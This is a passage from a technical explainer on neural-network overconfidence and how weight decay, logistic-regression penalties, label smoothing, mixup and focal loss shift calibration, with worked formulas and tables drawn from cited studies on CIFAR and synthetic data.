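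| λ | Multiplier *c* | Confidence | Signed gap on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.2 | 99.5% | +9.5 points |
| 0.01 | 3.4 | 96.6% | +6.6 points |
| 0.05 | 2.1 | 89.4% | −0.6 points |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 83.7% | −6.3 points |

As λ increases, this network's ECE would go from 9.5% to 6.6%, then to 0.6% and back up to 6.3%. A plot of ECE against λ would fall and then rise, but it wouldn't show that the network was overconfident in the falling part and underconfident in the rising part. These values of λ aren't comparable with those for real networks, which have millions of weights.

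Weight decay also restrains the growth of weights in real networks. In *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025), three types of network were trained on CIFAR-10, and a measure of weight size grew steadily during training without weight decay but not with it.

### Why the last layer matters most

In many layers, the size of the weights makes no difference to the predictions, because Batch Normalization rescales each filter's output to a standard spread. Doubling a filter's weights doubles its output, but the rescaling halves it again. Weight decay still affects these layers, mainly by changing how training proceeds, because a gradient step of a given size changes a small weight proportionally more than a large one.

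Nothing normally rescales the logits, so the weights of the last layer still determine how large they are. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer*, proved that during a single training step, weight decay on the last layer has the same effect as dividing the logits by a temperature of

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1 - \eta\lambda}$$

This is always above 1, so it lowers confidence, but the gradient in the same step usually raises it. The proof requires a linear last layer trained with cross-entropy, which most image classifiers have.

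The experiments used graph networks, which classify linked items and tend to be underconfident. On Cora, a collection of research papers linked by citations, reducing weight decay in only the last layer improved calibration far more than changing it in every layer. Changing it in every layer also lowered accuracy.

Experiments on images also suggest that overconfidence depends on the size of the logits. Joo and Chung (2020), in *Revisiting Explicit Regularization in Neural Networks for Well-Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty*, penalised the size of the logits instead of the size of the weights. For a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, this reduced the typical size of the logit vector from 43.8 to 10.6 and the ECE from 13.95% to 5.52%, while accuracy rose from 74.6% to 75.8%. Across the penalties they tried, the total size of the weights often increased and never fell by more than 2%, so a network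 can evidently become much less confident without having smaller weights overall.

*Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (Ni, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) retrained only the final classifier of a 50-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10, hiding a random selection of the classifier's weights in each epoch. A few epochs of this brought the reliability diagram closer to the diagonal. The features learned by the earlier layers did not change, so the classifier must have produced at least part of the miscalibration.

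### How far the improvement goes

Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, trained a 16-layer ResNet with extra filters on CIFAR-10, and other networks on three non-image tasks. For each task, they tried a range of weight decay strengths (λ) and chose the one with the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) on validation data. The table compares single networks trained with no weight decay and with the chosen amount.

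| Task | Chosen λ | Test error without → with | ECE without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00075 | 8.08% → 4.91% | 5.8% → 1.2% |
| News articles | 0.000056 | 12.09% → 9.96% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| Forest types | 0.000056 | 3.25% → 3.39% | 0.7% → 0.3% |
| Chemical compounds | 0.0032 | 19.02% → 20.10% | 14.3% → 4.2% |

On CIFAR-10, calibration improved partly because the test error fell, but the expected calibration error (ECE) also fell relative to the test error, from 72% of it to 24%. On the forest-type and chemical-compound data, calibration improved even though the networks made slightly more mistakes.

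Averaging the probabilities of several networks also tends to lower confidence, so a group of networks needs less weight decay. Four CIFAR-10 networks trained without weight decay had an ECE of 1.8% when averaged, compared with 5.8% for a single network. In three of the four tasks, the best λ shrank as Fredsgaard and Schmidt averaged more networks.

In the best-known sweep, from 2017, Guo and colleagues varied the weight decay of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, with data augmentation and Batch Normalization as the only other regularisation. Too little or too much weight decay increased the classification error, but the ECE kept falling as weight decay increased well past the most accurate setting. The ECE rose slightly at the highest values, which they thought might be an artefact of a penalty so strong that it interfered with training.

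The best ImageNet networks of 2015 used about a tenth as much weight decay as those of previous years, partly because Batch Normalization seemed to make it less necessary. Using less can be sensible if accuracy is the only target, but it leaves the logits freer to grow and may be one reason why the networks of that period were so overconfident.

### A curve that falls and then rises

Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Calibration Bottleneck*, found a different curve for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. As weight decay increased, the ECE first fell and then rose. They treat the rise as a real effect of too much weight decay, whereas the 2017 paper suggested that such a rise might be an artefact.

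In coursework titled *On the overconfidence of modern neural networks*, two University of Edinburgh students trained networks on EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits and letters. They also found that too much regularisation harmed calibration, as well as accuracy, although increasing it improved calibration at first. They noted that this contradicted the 2017 result.

The coursework is much weaker evidence than the two papers. One of the students later wrote that they should have used a validation set. Their baseline network was also already well calibrated, so regularisation had little overconfidence to remove, and a stronger penalty could soon have made the network underconfident. The 110-layer ResNet started out badly overconfident and could take far more weight decay before becoming underconfident. The EMNIST result may therefore have little bearing on CIFAR-100.

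The two CIFAR-100 papers are harder to reconcile because their networks differ greatly in depth, and the same λ can have different effects under different training schedules. The slight rise at the end of the 2017 curve could even be the start of the same upward trend. Either way, adding weight decay will not necessarily keep improving the ECE.

### Is the rising arm underconfidence?

The ECE may rise at high weight decay because the logits have become too small, as in the last row of the two-class example. This must happen eventually in a linear classifier, because a strong enough penalty pushes every logit towards zero while the predicted labels can remain largely correct. For deep networks on CIFAR-100, the published curves don't show whether this is the cause, because both papers plot the ECE against weight decay rather than the signed gap.

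In 2020, Joo and Chung measured the logits of a ResNet at different strengths of weight decay (λ). They worked out how large the logits would have to be for good calibration by finding the best temperature for a network trained with λ = 0.0001. Up to λ = 0.001, stronger weight decay improved calibration, but the logits stayed well above that size. From λ = 0.003 upwards, all the weights collapsed to zero. At λ = 0.003 this happened around epoch 50, when the decay overwhelmed the gradient.

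As weight decay increased, their network's logits went from too large to negligible, and none of the few strengths they tried gave logits of the right size. A value between 0.001 and 0.003 might have come closer. Their version of weight decay shrinks the weights at a fixed rate per step, so their values of λ don't correspond to those in the other studies.

A complete collapse cannot explain the rise in ECE either, because a network that gives every class the same probability has an ECE close to zero.

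A second curve from Wang and Zhang suggests another explanation. They corrected each network with temperature scaling and measured the ECE again. The corrected ECE rose steadily with weight decay and was almost always lower than the uncorrected ECE, so it acts roughly as a floor. As weight decay removes the overconfidence that temperature scaling could also remove, the uncorrected ECE falls towards this rising floor and must eventually rise with it.

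On this reading, at least part of the rise in calibration error at large λ probably comes from a mixture of overconfident and underconfident predictions. If the network were underconfident across the board, a temperature below 1 would sharpen the probabilities and remove most of the error. The network may also be underconfident on average at the largest λ. Plotting the signed gap between confidence and accuracy, or the fitted temperature, against λ would show which effect dominates.

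### Errors that a temperature cannot remove

The rise in the corrected ECE matters because many people apply temperature scaling after training. The table gives results for one of the networks that Wang and Zhang trained with two strengths of weight decay, with ECE and NLL measured after temperature scaling.

| Data set | λ | Accuracy | Corrected ECE | Corrected NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 94.4% | 0.83% | 0.181 |
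| CIFAR-10 | 0.0005 | 95.1% | 1.03% | 0.169 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0001 | 73.8% | 2.61% | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0005 | 77.3% | 4.60% | 0.92 |

A second network gave much the same result on CIFAR-100, where its corrected ECE rose from 2.73% to 4.04%. The difference on CIFAR-100 is large enough to take seriously, but the difference on CIFAR-10 is only a fifth of a percentage point, too small to mean much on 10,000 test images.

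Wang and Zhang conclude that choosing the weight decay with the lowest uncorrected ECE may work less well than training normally and correcting the confidence afterwards. That is good advice for someone who cares mainly about calibration, but the stronger weight decay also gave a lower NLL on both CIFAR sets, even after correction. By that measure, the 3.5-point gain in accuracy on CIFAR-100 outweighed the loss in calibration.

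To find where in the network the damage arises, they took a trained network and removed all the layers after a chosen one. They then trained a linear classifier on that layer's output for ten epochs and corrected its confidence with a temperature. They repeated this for several layers and for networks trained with λ between 0.00005 and 0.0005.

Accuracy rose with depth. The corrected ECE fell through the lower layers, was lowest in the middle or upper part of the network, and then climbed sharply in the last few layers. In the 18-layer ResNet, going from layer 15 to layer 17 raised average accuracy by only 0.14 points but made the corrected ECE much worse. At the layer where the corrected ECE was lowest, networks with very different amounts of weight decay had nearly the same value, and differences between them appeared only in the layers above.

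They attribute this to the top layers compressing the image too much. A layer that keeps only the information needed to name the class may discard the details that distinguish a clear picture of a willow from a doubtful one. To measure this, they trained a small decoder to reconstruct the original image from each layer's output. Reconstruction got worse with depth and declined suddenly in the last few layers, where the corrected ECE also rose. The amount of weight decay made little difference at layers 11 and 13, but at layers 15 and 17, networks with more weight decay lost more of the image.

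These measurements show that compression and poor calibration occur together, but something else about the top layers could be causing both. Wang and Zhang therefore changed the training itself. They froze the layers one group at a time, starting from the top, so that the top layers trained only briefly and the lowest ones trained to the end. At λ = 0.0005, the first network's corrected ECE on CIFAR-100 was 4.60% with ordinary training and 0.93% with this method, while accuracy fell from 77.3% to 75.5%.

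Freezing the top layers also made compression much less dependent on weight decay, which supports the explanation. But freezing layers limits what the network can learn in other ways, as the lower accuracy suggests, so this isn't a clean test. Ni and colleagues add that the method is very sensitive to the network type and data set, and that it can prevent training from converging.

Weight decay seems to affect confidence in two ways. It makes the logits smaller, which temperature scaling could do equally well after training. It also changes what the top layers learn, which can improve accuracy but leaves errors in the confidence scores that no single temperature can correct.

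### Dropout, data augmentation and early stopping

Other common forms of regularisation have less predictable effects on confidence. Dropout can help, particularly if it stays on during testing and the user averages the probabilities from many runs, which is called Monte Carlo dropout. The Edinburgh students found that this method significantly improved the calibration of a large network on CIFAR-100.

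Joo and Chung tested Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-100 by scoring how well low confidence identified a ResNet's mistakes. The ordinary network scored 1.55 and the network with dropout scored 5.94, where higher is better. Networks trained with a direct penalty on the logits scored between 5.10 and 10.24, depending on the penalty, and needed one run per image instead of the 100 used with dropout. According to earlier work that Ni and colleagues review, the effect of dropout on calibration depends strongly on the dropout rate and on the type and depth of the network, so a rate that works for one network may not suit another.

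Ordinary data augmentation does not prevent overconfidence by itself. The CIFAR-10 networks that Fredsgaard and Schmidt trained without weight decay still had an ECE of 5.8%, even though their training images were randomly shifted and mirrored. The 50-layer ResNet with an ECE of 13.95% on CIFAR-100 was trained with both augmentation and a little weight decay. Neither experiment included a network trained without augmentation, so neither measured how much worse the overconfidence would have been without it.

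Fredsgaard and Schmidt trained groups of networks without weight decay and compared two early-stopping rules. One stopped each network at its own best validation loss, and the other stopped all of them at the group's best. Training lasted longer under the second rule, and the individual networks made fewer mistakes, but their calibration was generally worse, as one would expect if their logits had kept growing.

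Joo and Chung found less benefit from short training. Limiting the number of epochs improved the ECE of a 50-layer ResNet only slightly on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 longer training was slightly better because accuracy improved. They point out that the logits were already very large early in training, so stopping early would not have kept them small.

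## Sample size and penalty strength in a model that can be solved exactly

Experiments on CIFAR suggest that a small training set usually makes a network more overconfident and that moderate weight decay makes it less so, but they don't give a rule for choosing the amount of weight decay based on the number of images. Researchers can calculate both effects in logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy.

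Logistic regression describes each input by *d* numbers, called features. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a logit *z*. With two classes, the probability of class 1 is

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

which is what softmax gives for two logits that differ by *z*. The classifier learns its weights from *n* labelled examples. Researchers can add a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the average loss, where the length $\lVert w\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. In plain gradient descent, this is the same thing as weight decay of strength λ.

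### Overconfidence with the right model and plenty of data

A linear classifier with more features than examples can usually fit even noisy labels perfectly, so overconfidence is expected. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) proves that logistic regression without a penalty is overconfident even with far more examples than features.

Their setting favours the classifier. The features follow independent bell curves, and the labels come from a logistic model with true weights $w_\star$, so the classifier could in principle learn exactly the right probabilities. Bai and colleagues let *n* and *d* grow together at a fixed ratio. They showed that when *d*/*n* is small, at every confidence *p* between 0.5 and 1,

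$$p - \text{accuracy at confidence } p \;\approx\; C_p\,\frac{d}{n}, \qquad C_p > 0$$

Halving the training set therefore roughly doubles the overconfidence. The constant $C_p$ depends on *p* and on the length of the true weights. For true weights of length 1, it is about 1.3 when *p* is 0.9. Predictions made at 90% confidence would then be right about 88.7% of the time with 100 examples per feature, but only about 83% or 84% of the time with 20.

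In simulations with 100 features and 400 to 10,000 examples, the classifier was overconfident at every sample size. The calculated curves nearly matched the average simulated curves, although the proof covers only the limit of infinitely many features.

Textbook statistics gives a different result because it keeps the number of features, *d*, fixed while *n* grows. The error at a given confidence is then about equally likely to be positive or negative. It is mostly random variation, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ and hides a systematic error that shrinks like *d*/*n*. With two features and 2,000 examples, *d*/*n* is 0.001 and $1/\sqrt{n}$ is about 0.022, so the systematic error hardly matters. With 100 features and the same number of examples, *d*/*n* is 0.05, and the systematic error matters a lot.

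### Weights that are too long or point the wrong way

The exact error at confidence *p* depends on the length of the learned weights $\hat w$ and on the angle θ between them and the true weights:

$$\text{error at } p = p - \mathbb{E}_Z\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert w_\star\rVert}{\lVert\hat w\rVert}\cos\theta\;\sigma^{-1}(p) + \sin\theta\,\lVert w_\star\rVert\,Z\right)\right]$$

Here $\sigma^{-1}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the logit that gives probability *p*, *Z* is drawn from the standard normal distribution, and $\mathbb{E}_Z$ is the average over *Z*. A positive error means overconfidence.

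The expression inside σ is the true logit of an input to which the classifier assigns confidence *p*. That confidence fixes how far the input lies in the direction of the learned weights, but the true logit depends on how far the input lies in the direction of the true weights. If the two directions differ, part of the true logit comes from features of the input that do not affect the classifier's output. The term with *Z* describes this part, which varies from one input to the next.

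Suppose the true weights have length 2 and the classifier is 90% confident, a logit of 2.20. If the cosine between the learned and true weights is 0.9, they point about 26 degrees apart.

| Learned length | cos θ | Average true logit | True probability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1 | 2.20 | 90.0% | 0 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 1.76 | 85.3% | +4.7 points |
| 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.98 | 85.0% | +5.0 points |
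| 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.58 | 79.9% | +10.1 points |
| 1.6 | 0.9 | 2.47 | 89.9% | +0.1 points |
| 1.2 | 0.9 | 3.30 | 95.1% | −5.1 points |

Weights that are too long exaggerate every logit, as in the second row. The weights in the third row have the correct length but the wrong direction, and they cause about as much overconfidence. The wrong direction lowers the average true logit from 2.20 to 1.98, which alone would give a probability of 87.8%. Variation around that average lowers the probability further, to 85.0%, because σ flattens as the logit rises. For example, true logits of 1 and 3 give probabilities of 73% and 95%, which average 84%, while a logit of 2 gives 88%.

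Shortening the weights can compensate for a wrong direction. At a length of 1.6 the classifier is almost perfectly calibrated at this confidence, although its weights are shorter than the true ones. At 1.2 it is underconfident.

Both faults arise from random error in the learned weights. With many features, nearly all of this error is at right angles to the true weights, so it both lengthens and tilts the learned weights. For true weights of length 1 and 20 examples per feature, the squared length of the error is about 0.24. By Pythagoras's theorem, this alone would raise the length from 1 to 1.11 and lower the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights to 0.90. A tilt of 26 degrees is therefore realistic even with this many examples. Training also stretches the weights by about 5% along the true direction.

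Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, built a correction from the angle. Their method discards the learned length and averages the probability over as much random variation as the angle implies. Replacing σ with a similar curve based on the normal distribution, as they do in part of their analysis, gives a simple formula for the length that calibrates the classifier:

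$$\lVert\hat w\rVert \approx \frac{\lVert w_\star\rVert\cos\theta}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\lVert w_\star\rVert^2\sin^2\theta}}$$

For the example above, this is 1.58. Since *p* does not appear in the formula, a single length calibrates the classifier at nearly every confidence. *Rethinking Early Stopping* derives a similar condition for inputs that form two clusters, one per class.

A calibrated classifier's confidence can still be wrong for individual inputs. In the row with length 1.6, about two thirds of the inputs given 90% confidence have true probabilities between 83% and 97%. Shortening the weights corrects the average but does not narrow this range, which depends on the angle.

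### Underconfidence by construction, and a check on CIFAR-10

Bai and colleagues also asked whether a classifier without a penalty is always overconfident. They replaced σ with other S-shaped curves, in both the model that generates the labels and the classifier, and matched the loss to the curve. If the curve is flattening out where it reaches *p*, the classifier is overconfident at *p* when *d*/*n* is small enough.

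To get underconfidence, they needed a curve that steepens there. They used one very close to

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{z - \sin z}{4\pi} \quad \text{for } z \text{ between } -2\pi \text{ and } 2\pi$$

which is nearly flat at zero and becomes steeper until *z* reaches π. Variation in the true logit now raises the average probability instead of lowering it. In simulations, this made the classifier underconfident, but only between about 0.50 and 0.51. No curve can produce underconfidence at every *p*, because a probability can't exceed 1 and the curve has to flatten out eventually. The example disproves a universal claim, but it has little practical importance, since classifiers normally use σ or softmax.

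To test the theory on real images, Bai and colleagues trained logistic regression on the first five classes of CIFAR-10. They had 25,000 training images and 3,072 features per image, or about eight images per feature. The classifier was overconfident on test images, especially at high confidence.

This overconfidence could have arisen because a linear classifier is a poor model of photographs. To test this, they replaced the real labels with random ones drawn from the trained classifier's predicted probabilities, then trained a new classifier on those. The overconfidence got worse, even though the linear model was now exactly right. So overconfidence on these images can occur without a wrong model, and with the real labels, the poor fit of the linear model may even have reduced it.

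### Raising the penalty

Bai and colleagues expected a penalty to improve calibration as long as it shortened the weights without tilting them much further. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, calculated a penalty's effect for any λ and any ratio of examples to features. In their main setting, the labels come from the probit model, which uses the cumulative normal distribution in place of σ and has an adjustable noise level.

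With *n*/*d* held at 5, the classifier went from overconfident to calibrated to underconfident as λ increased. The λ at which the calibration error reached zero was nearly the same at different confidence levels. This agrees with the formula above, in which the same length gives zero calibration error at every confidence level.

The two extremes are easiest to see for predictions made at 75% confidence:

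- **Almost no penalty.** At one high noise level, with fewer than about 2.4 examples per feature, the classifier can fit all its training labels, and nearly every confidence ends up close to 100%. The few inputs that still get 75% lie almost exactly on the boundary between the classes, so these predictions are right only half the time, an overconfidence of 25 points.
- **An enormous penalty.** The weights shrink towards zero and nearly every confidence falls to about 50%. Only very extreme inputs get 75%, and almost all of those predictions are right, which makes the classifier underconfident by 25 points.

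People usually choose λ by trying several values on validation data. They can pick the one with the lowest error or the one with the lowest cross-entropy. Clarté and colleagues found that the λ with the lowest cross-entropy is generally larger than the λ with the lowest error. At a moderate noise level, the two choices differed in test error by only about 0.01 percentage points, but the λ with the lowest cross-entropy usually gave better calibration.

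Test error in this model depends only on the direction of the weights, since their length affects only the confidence. Near the best λ, a little more penalty hardly changes the direction. The loss also depends on the length, so minimising it leads to the extra penalty that removes excess confidence. Choosing λ by validation loss therefore seems the better default for an ordinary user.

With many examples per feature and noisy labels, however, the λ with the lowest error gave the better calibration. With few examples per feature, the λ with the lowest loss made the classifier slightly underconfident. Clarté and colleagues also calculated the best probabilities obtainable from the same training data. Among inputs to which the classifier gave 75% confidence, these best probabilities varied more at the λ with the lowest loss than at the one with the lowest error. Better calibration on average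 therefore did not necessarily mean better probabilities for individual inputs.

### How the best penalty depends on the number of examples

The λ that calibrates the classifier should be roughly proportional to *d*/*n*. This is because a small penalty shortens the weights by an amount proportional to λ, and the overconfidence it has to cancel is proportional to *d*/*n*. When the true weights have length 1, extending Bai and colleagues' approximation to include a small penalty gives a required λ of about *d*/*n* itself, or 0.01 with 100 examples per feature and 0.05 with 20.

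That value, *d*/*n*, is also the penalty that yields the most probable weights given the training data, if the distribution from which the true weights were drawn is known. Clarté and colleagues tested this penalty on labels from a logistic model and found that it left the classifier overconfident. A single set of weights, even the most probable one, leaves out the uncertainty about what the weights are. Over the range they studied, both the λ with the lowest loss and the λ with the lowest error were larger than *d*/*n*, so it is safer to treat *d*/*n* as a lower limit than as a recommended setting.

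Cutting a training set to a tenth of its size without changing λ makes the penalty about ten times too weak. This may explain part of the extra overconfidence in the 2020 CIFAR-100 experiments, which used the same training recipe at every size.

Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, found a similar trade-off without assuming bell-shaped inputs. They studied kernel methods, which can learn curved boundaries, and proved an upper limit on a smoothed version of the calibration error. One part of the limit grows with λ. Another part shrinks as *n* grows, and also as λ grows, because a larger penalty keeps the classifier from fitting chance patterns in the training data. The λ that balances the two parts falls as *n* rises. The limit is a worst-case guarantee, so it is a less precise guide than the exact calculations,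 and it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

Stopping gradient descent early acts much like a penalty. Wu and colleagues compared the weights after *t* steps of size η, starting from zero, with those that a penalty of λ = 1/(η*t*) would give. With steps of size 0.1, for example, 1,000 steps correspond to a λ of 0.01, and 10,000 steps to a λ of 0.001. The match is loose, since the two sets of weights can point up to 45 degrees apart and the early-stopped weights can be about 0.6 to 3.4 times as long as the penalised ones.

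### When more data does not remove the error

The *d*/*n* law assumes that the labels come from a logistic model. Clarté and colleagues confirmed it for such labels with up to 10,000 examples per feature. With probit labels, however, the error of an unpenalised classifier did not shrink to zero.

At the high noise level, the classifier remained overconfident by about 0.11 percentage points at 75% confidence, however large the training set. That is too little to matter in practice. At a lower noise level, even with unlimited data, the classifier was overconfident at confidences below about 94% and underconfident above that. No single length for the weights could have calibrated it at every confidence level, because the curve it used had the wrong shape.

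The probit and logistic curves are very similar, whereas a linear classifier usually matches real data much less closely. The law therefore describes the part of overconfidence that comes from having too few examples. A wrong model can also increase or reduce overconfidence, and collecting more examples won't remove this effect.

### More weights than input features

In ordinary logistic regression, *d* is both the number of input features and the number of weights, so adding features makes the problem harder and the model larger. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, separated these two effects. They passed each input through a layer of fixed random weights to produce any number of new features, then trained logistic regression on those features. This amounts to a two-layer network in which only the last layer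 is trained.

They kept two examples per original input feature and varied the number of random features. The task was so noisy that even a classifier that knew the true probabilities would have mislabelled about a third of the inputs. With almost no penalty, overconfidence rose as the model grew and peaked at the size where it could just fit every training label. At that size, predictions made with 75% confidence were right only about half the time. Beyond the peak, adding weights improved calibration. The CIFAR-100 experiments on network width found a similar peak in one of their two designs, though nobody has shown that it has the same cause.

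The effect of the penalty on this curve depended on how its strength, λ, was chosen. Choosing λ for the lowest test error removed the corresponding peak in the error rate, but the classifier stayed overconfident at every size and its calibration error still peaked. Choosing λ for the lowest test loss gave better calibration, and the classifier went from overconfident to underconfident as the number of random features grew. A Bayesian method that averages over many plausible sets of weights stayed close to calibrated throughout. It needs no validation data to choose its penalty, but it can take far more computation.

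### What carries over to deep networks

The assumption of bell-shaped inputs seems to matter least. Li and Sur repeated their simulations with features that were either +1 or −1 or were spread evenly over a range, and their results remained accurate. They also trained a linear classifier on the 512 features that a 34-layer ResNet, pretrained on ImageNet, produced for each of 300 CIFAR-10 images. The correction based on the angle cut this classifier's ECE from 12.4% to 2.0%.

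The ResNet test used features from a real network, but Li and Sur generated the labels from a known linear model, so the classifier had the right form. They also supplied the true angle, because their method of estimating it was unstable on real features. The experiment is good evidence that the geometry applies to real features, but it doesn't test whether real labels follow the same pattern.

Fixed features are a much bigger simplification. A deep network learns its features from the same images as its final weights, so the number of images affects both. It has no obvious counterpart to *d*, and the experiment with random features shows that the number of weights is a poor substitute. The *d*/*n* law therefore can't predict how overconfident a ResNet trained on 5,000 images will be.

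The linear model is also simpler because its loss is convex. Training can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one, and with a penalty the loss has exactly one minimum. If training runs long enough, the final weights therefore depend only on the data and λ. A deep network's final weights can also depend on its starting weights and learning-rate schedule, and weight decay affects the path training takes as well as where it ends. In one of the ResNet experiments described earlier, tripling λ made all the weights collapse to zero. In logistic regression, the weights shrink smoothly as λ rises, without such an abrupt collapse.

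The linear model supports the idea that stronger weight decay can turn overconfidence into underconfidence by shrinking the logits. But it can't fully explain the deep-network curves on CIFAR-100, where the calibration error left after temperature scaling rose with weight decay. In the linear model with the right labels, dividing the logits by one number removes nearly all the error at any λ. The error left in the deep networks must come from something the linear model omits, and the effect of weight decay on the learned features is a likely candidate.

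## Training on softened labels and the move to underconfidence

Weight decay limits confidence indirectly, by shrinking the weights that produce the logits. Researchers can also limit it by changing the labels or the loss. An ordinary (hard) label sets a target of 100% for the correct class, which no finite logits can reach. With label smoothing, mixup or an entropy penalty, the loss is lowest at a confidence below 100%, while focal loss weakens the pressure to reach 100%. All four methods can correct overconfidence, but they can also overcorrect and make the classifier underconfident.

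### Label smoothing

Label smoothing takes a share ε of the target away from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all *K* classes. In the formula that Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, used,

$$\text{target}_k = (1-\varepsilon)\,y_k + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The correct class therefore has a target of 1 − ε + ε/*K*. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the targets, which happens at a fixed gap between the correct logit and the rest. Any larger gap raises the loss. The table works this out for ε = 0.1, with an assumed accuracy for each image set.

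| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Target for the correct class | 0.9 + 0.1/10 = 0.91 | 0.9 + 0.1/100 = 0.901 |
| Target for each other class | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Logit gap with the lowest loss | log 91 = 4.5 | log 901 = 6.8 |
| Assumed test accuracy | 95% | 75% |
| Signed gap if test confidence equals the target | −4 points | +15 points |

The same amount of label smoothing gives almost the same targets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but accuracy is lower on CIFAR-100. A network that reproduces its targets is therefore underconfident on CIFAR-10, but can still be overconfident by up to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-100.

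Confidence is usually somewhat lower on test images than on training images, so the real signed gaps should be lower than those in the table. Müller and colleagues plotted the output of the layer before the logits and found that smoothing packed the training images of each class into a tight cluster. The validation images spread out from the cluster towards the other classes, which gave them a range of confidences. A CIFAR-10 network with 95% accuracy is therefore likely to be underconfident by more than 4 points. A CIFAR-100 network could be either overconfident or underconfident.

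"When Does Label Smoothing Help?" (2019) reports that a 56-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 with hard labels was clearly overconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 15.0%. Label smoothing with ε = 0.05 cut this to 2.4%, about as good as the 2.1% from temperature scaling. The paper does not report an ECE for CIFAR-10.

Choosing ε by accuracy alone can make a network underconfident. When Müller and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with increasing amounts of smoothing, its accuracy kept improving up to ε = 0.6. At that strength the target for the correct class is 0.46, so a network with 93% accuracy would be underconfident by about 47 points.

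### Mixup

Mixup blends pairs of training images and blends their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{x} = m\,x_i + (1-m)\,x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = m\,y_i + (1-m)\,y_j$$

A blend of 70% cat image and 30% truck image gets the label 70% cat, 30% truck. The share *m* is random and follows a Beta(α, α) distribution, where α controls how strongly the images are blended. With a small α, most values of *m* are close to 0 or 1, so most blends look almost like ordinary images. With α = 1, all values are equally likely. The larger of the two shares averages 90% when α is 0.2, 84% when it is 0.4 and 75% when it is 1.

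Mixup changes both the images and the labels, and either change could affect confidence. Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, separated the two effects by blending the images but giving each blend the hard label of whichever image had the larger share. This version lacked the calibration benefit of full mixup, so the benefit requires the softened labels.

They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 1,000 epochs. The training loss fell to zero early in ordinary training, but with mixup it stayed well above zero and the ECE showed no upward trend. Mixup rarely produces the same blend twice, so a network can't memorise the training set and then keep lowering its loss by enlarging its logits.

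Of the α values they tried, those between 0.2 and 0.4 gave the lowest ECE. Larger values made the networks underconfident. The researchers suggest that some heavily blended images resemble real images of another class but carry a different, softened label.

### Entropy penalties and focal loss

An entropy penalty leaves the labels alone and adds a term to the loss that rewards spread-out probabilities:

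$$\text{loss} = -\log p_y - \beta H(p)$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class, $H(p)$ is the entropy of the probabilities and β is the strength of the penalty. The loss on an image is lowest where

$$\log\frac{(K-1)\,p_y}{1-p_y} = \frac{1}{\beta\,p_y}$$

The resulting confidence depends strongly on β. It is 99.96% with ten classes and β = 0.1, which is hardly a limit, but 28% with a hundred classes and β = 1.

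Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by $(1-p_y)^\gamma$. Mukhoti and colleagues worked out how this changes each training step. For the weights of the last layer, the gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

$$g(p,\gamma) = (1-p)^\gamma - \gamma\,p\,(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\log p$$

With γ = 3, this factor is 1.29 when the correct class has a probability of 10%, 0.38 at 50% and 0.004 at 90%. Training therefore puts more weight than usual on images that the network gets badly wrong, and almost none on those it already classifies with confidence. If γ is 7 or more, the factor is close to zero even at 50%, so the network stops learning while its predictions are still ambiguous, and training fails.

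Focal loss is related to the entropy penalty. Mukhoti and colleagues proved that, for γ of at least 1, focal loss is never smaller than the cross-entropy minus γ times the entropy. But with a hard label, focal loss is still lowest at 100% confidence, so a network could in principle reach 100% with enough training.

When labels are uncertain, focal loss can produce underconfidence even with unlimited data. Suppose that 90% of the images with a certain appearance belong to the first of two classes. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probability of that class is 90%, but focal loss is lowest at 77% with γ = 1 and at 65% with γ = 3. Focal loss is therefore not a proper scoring rule.

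### Which way the error goes

The ECE does not show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident, but a fitted temperature usually does. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, so a network that needs one is mainly overconfident, and a network that needs a temperature below 1 is mainly underconfident. In 2020, Mukhoti and colleagues trained four types of network on each CIFAR set and searched in steps of 0.1 for the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on validation images. The table gives the ECE before temperature scaling, with the chosen temperature in brackets.

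| Network | Hard labels | Label smoothing, ε = 0.05 | Focal loss, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | |
| ResNet-50 | 4.4% (2.5) | 3.0% (0.9) | 1.5% (1.1) |
| ResNet-110 | 4.4% (2.8) | 2.1% (1.0) | 1.6% (1.1) |
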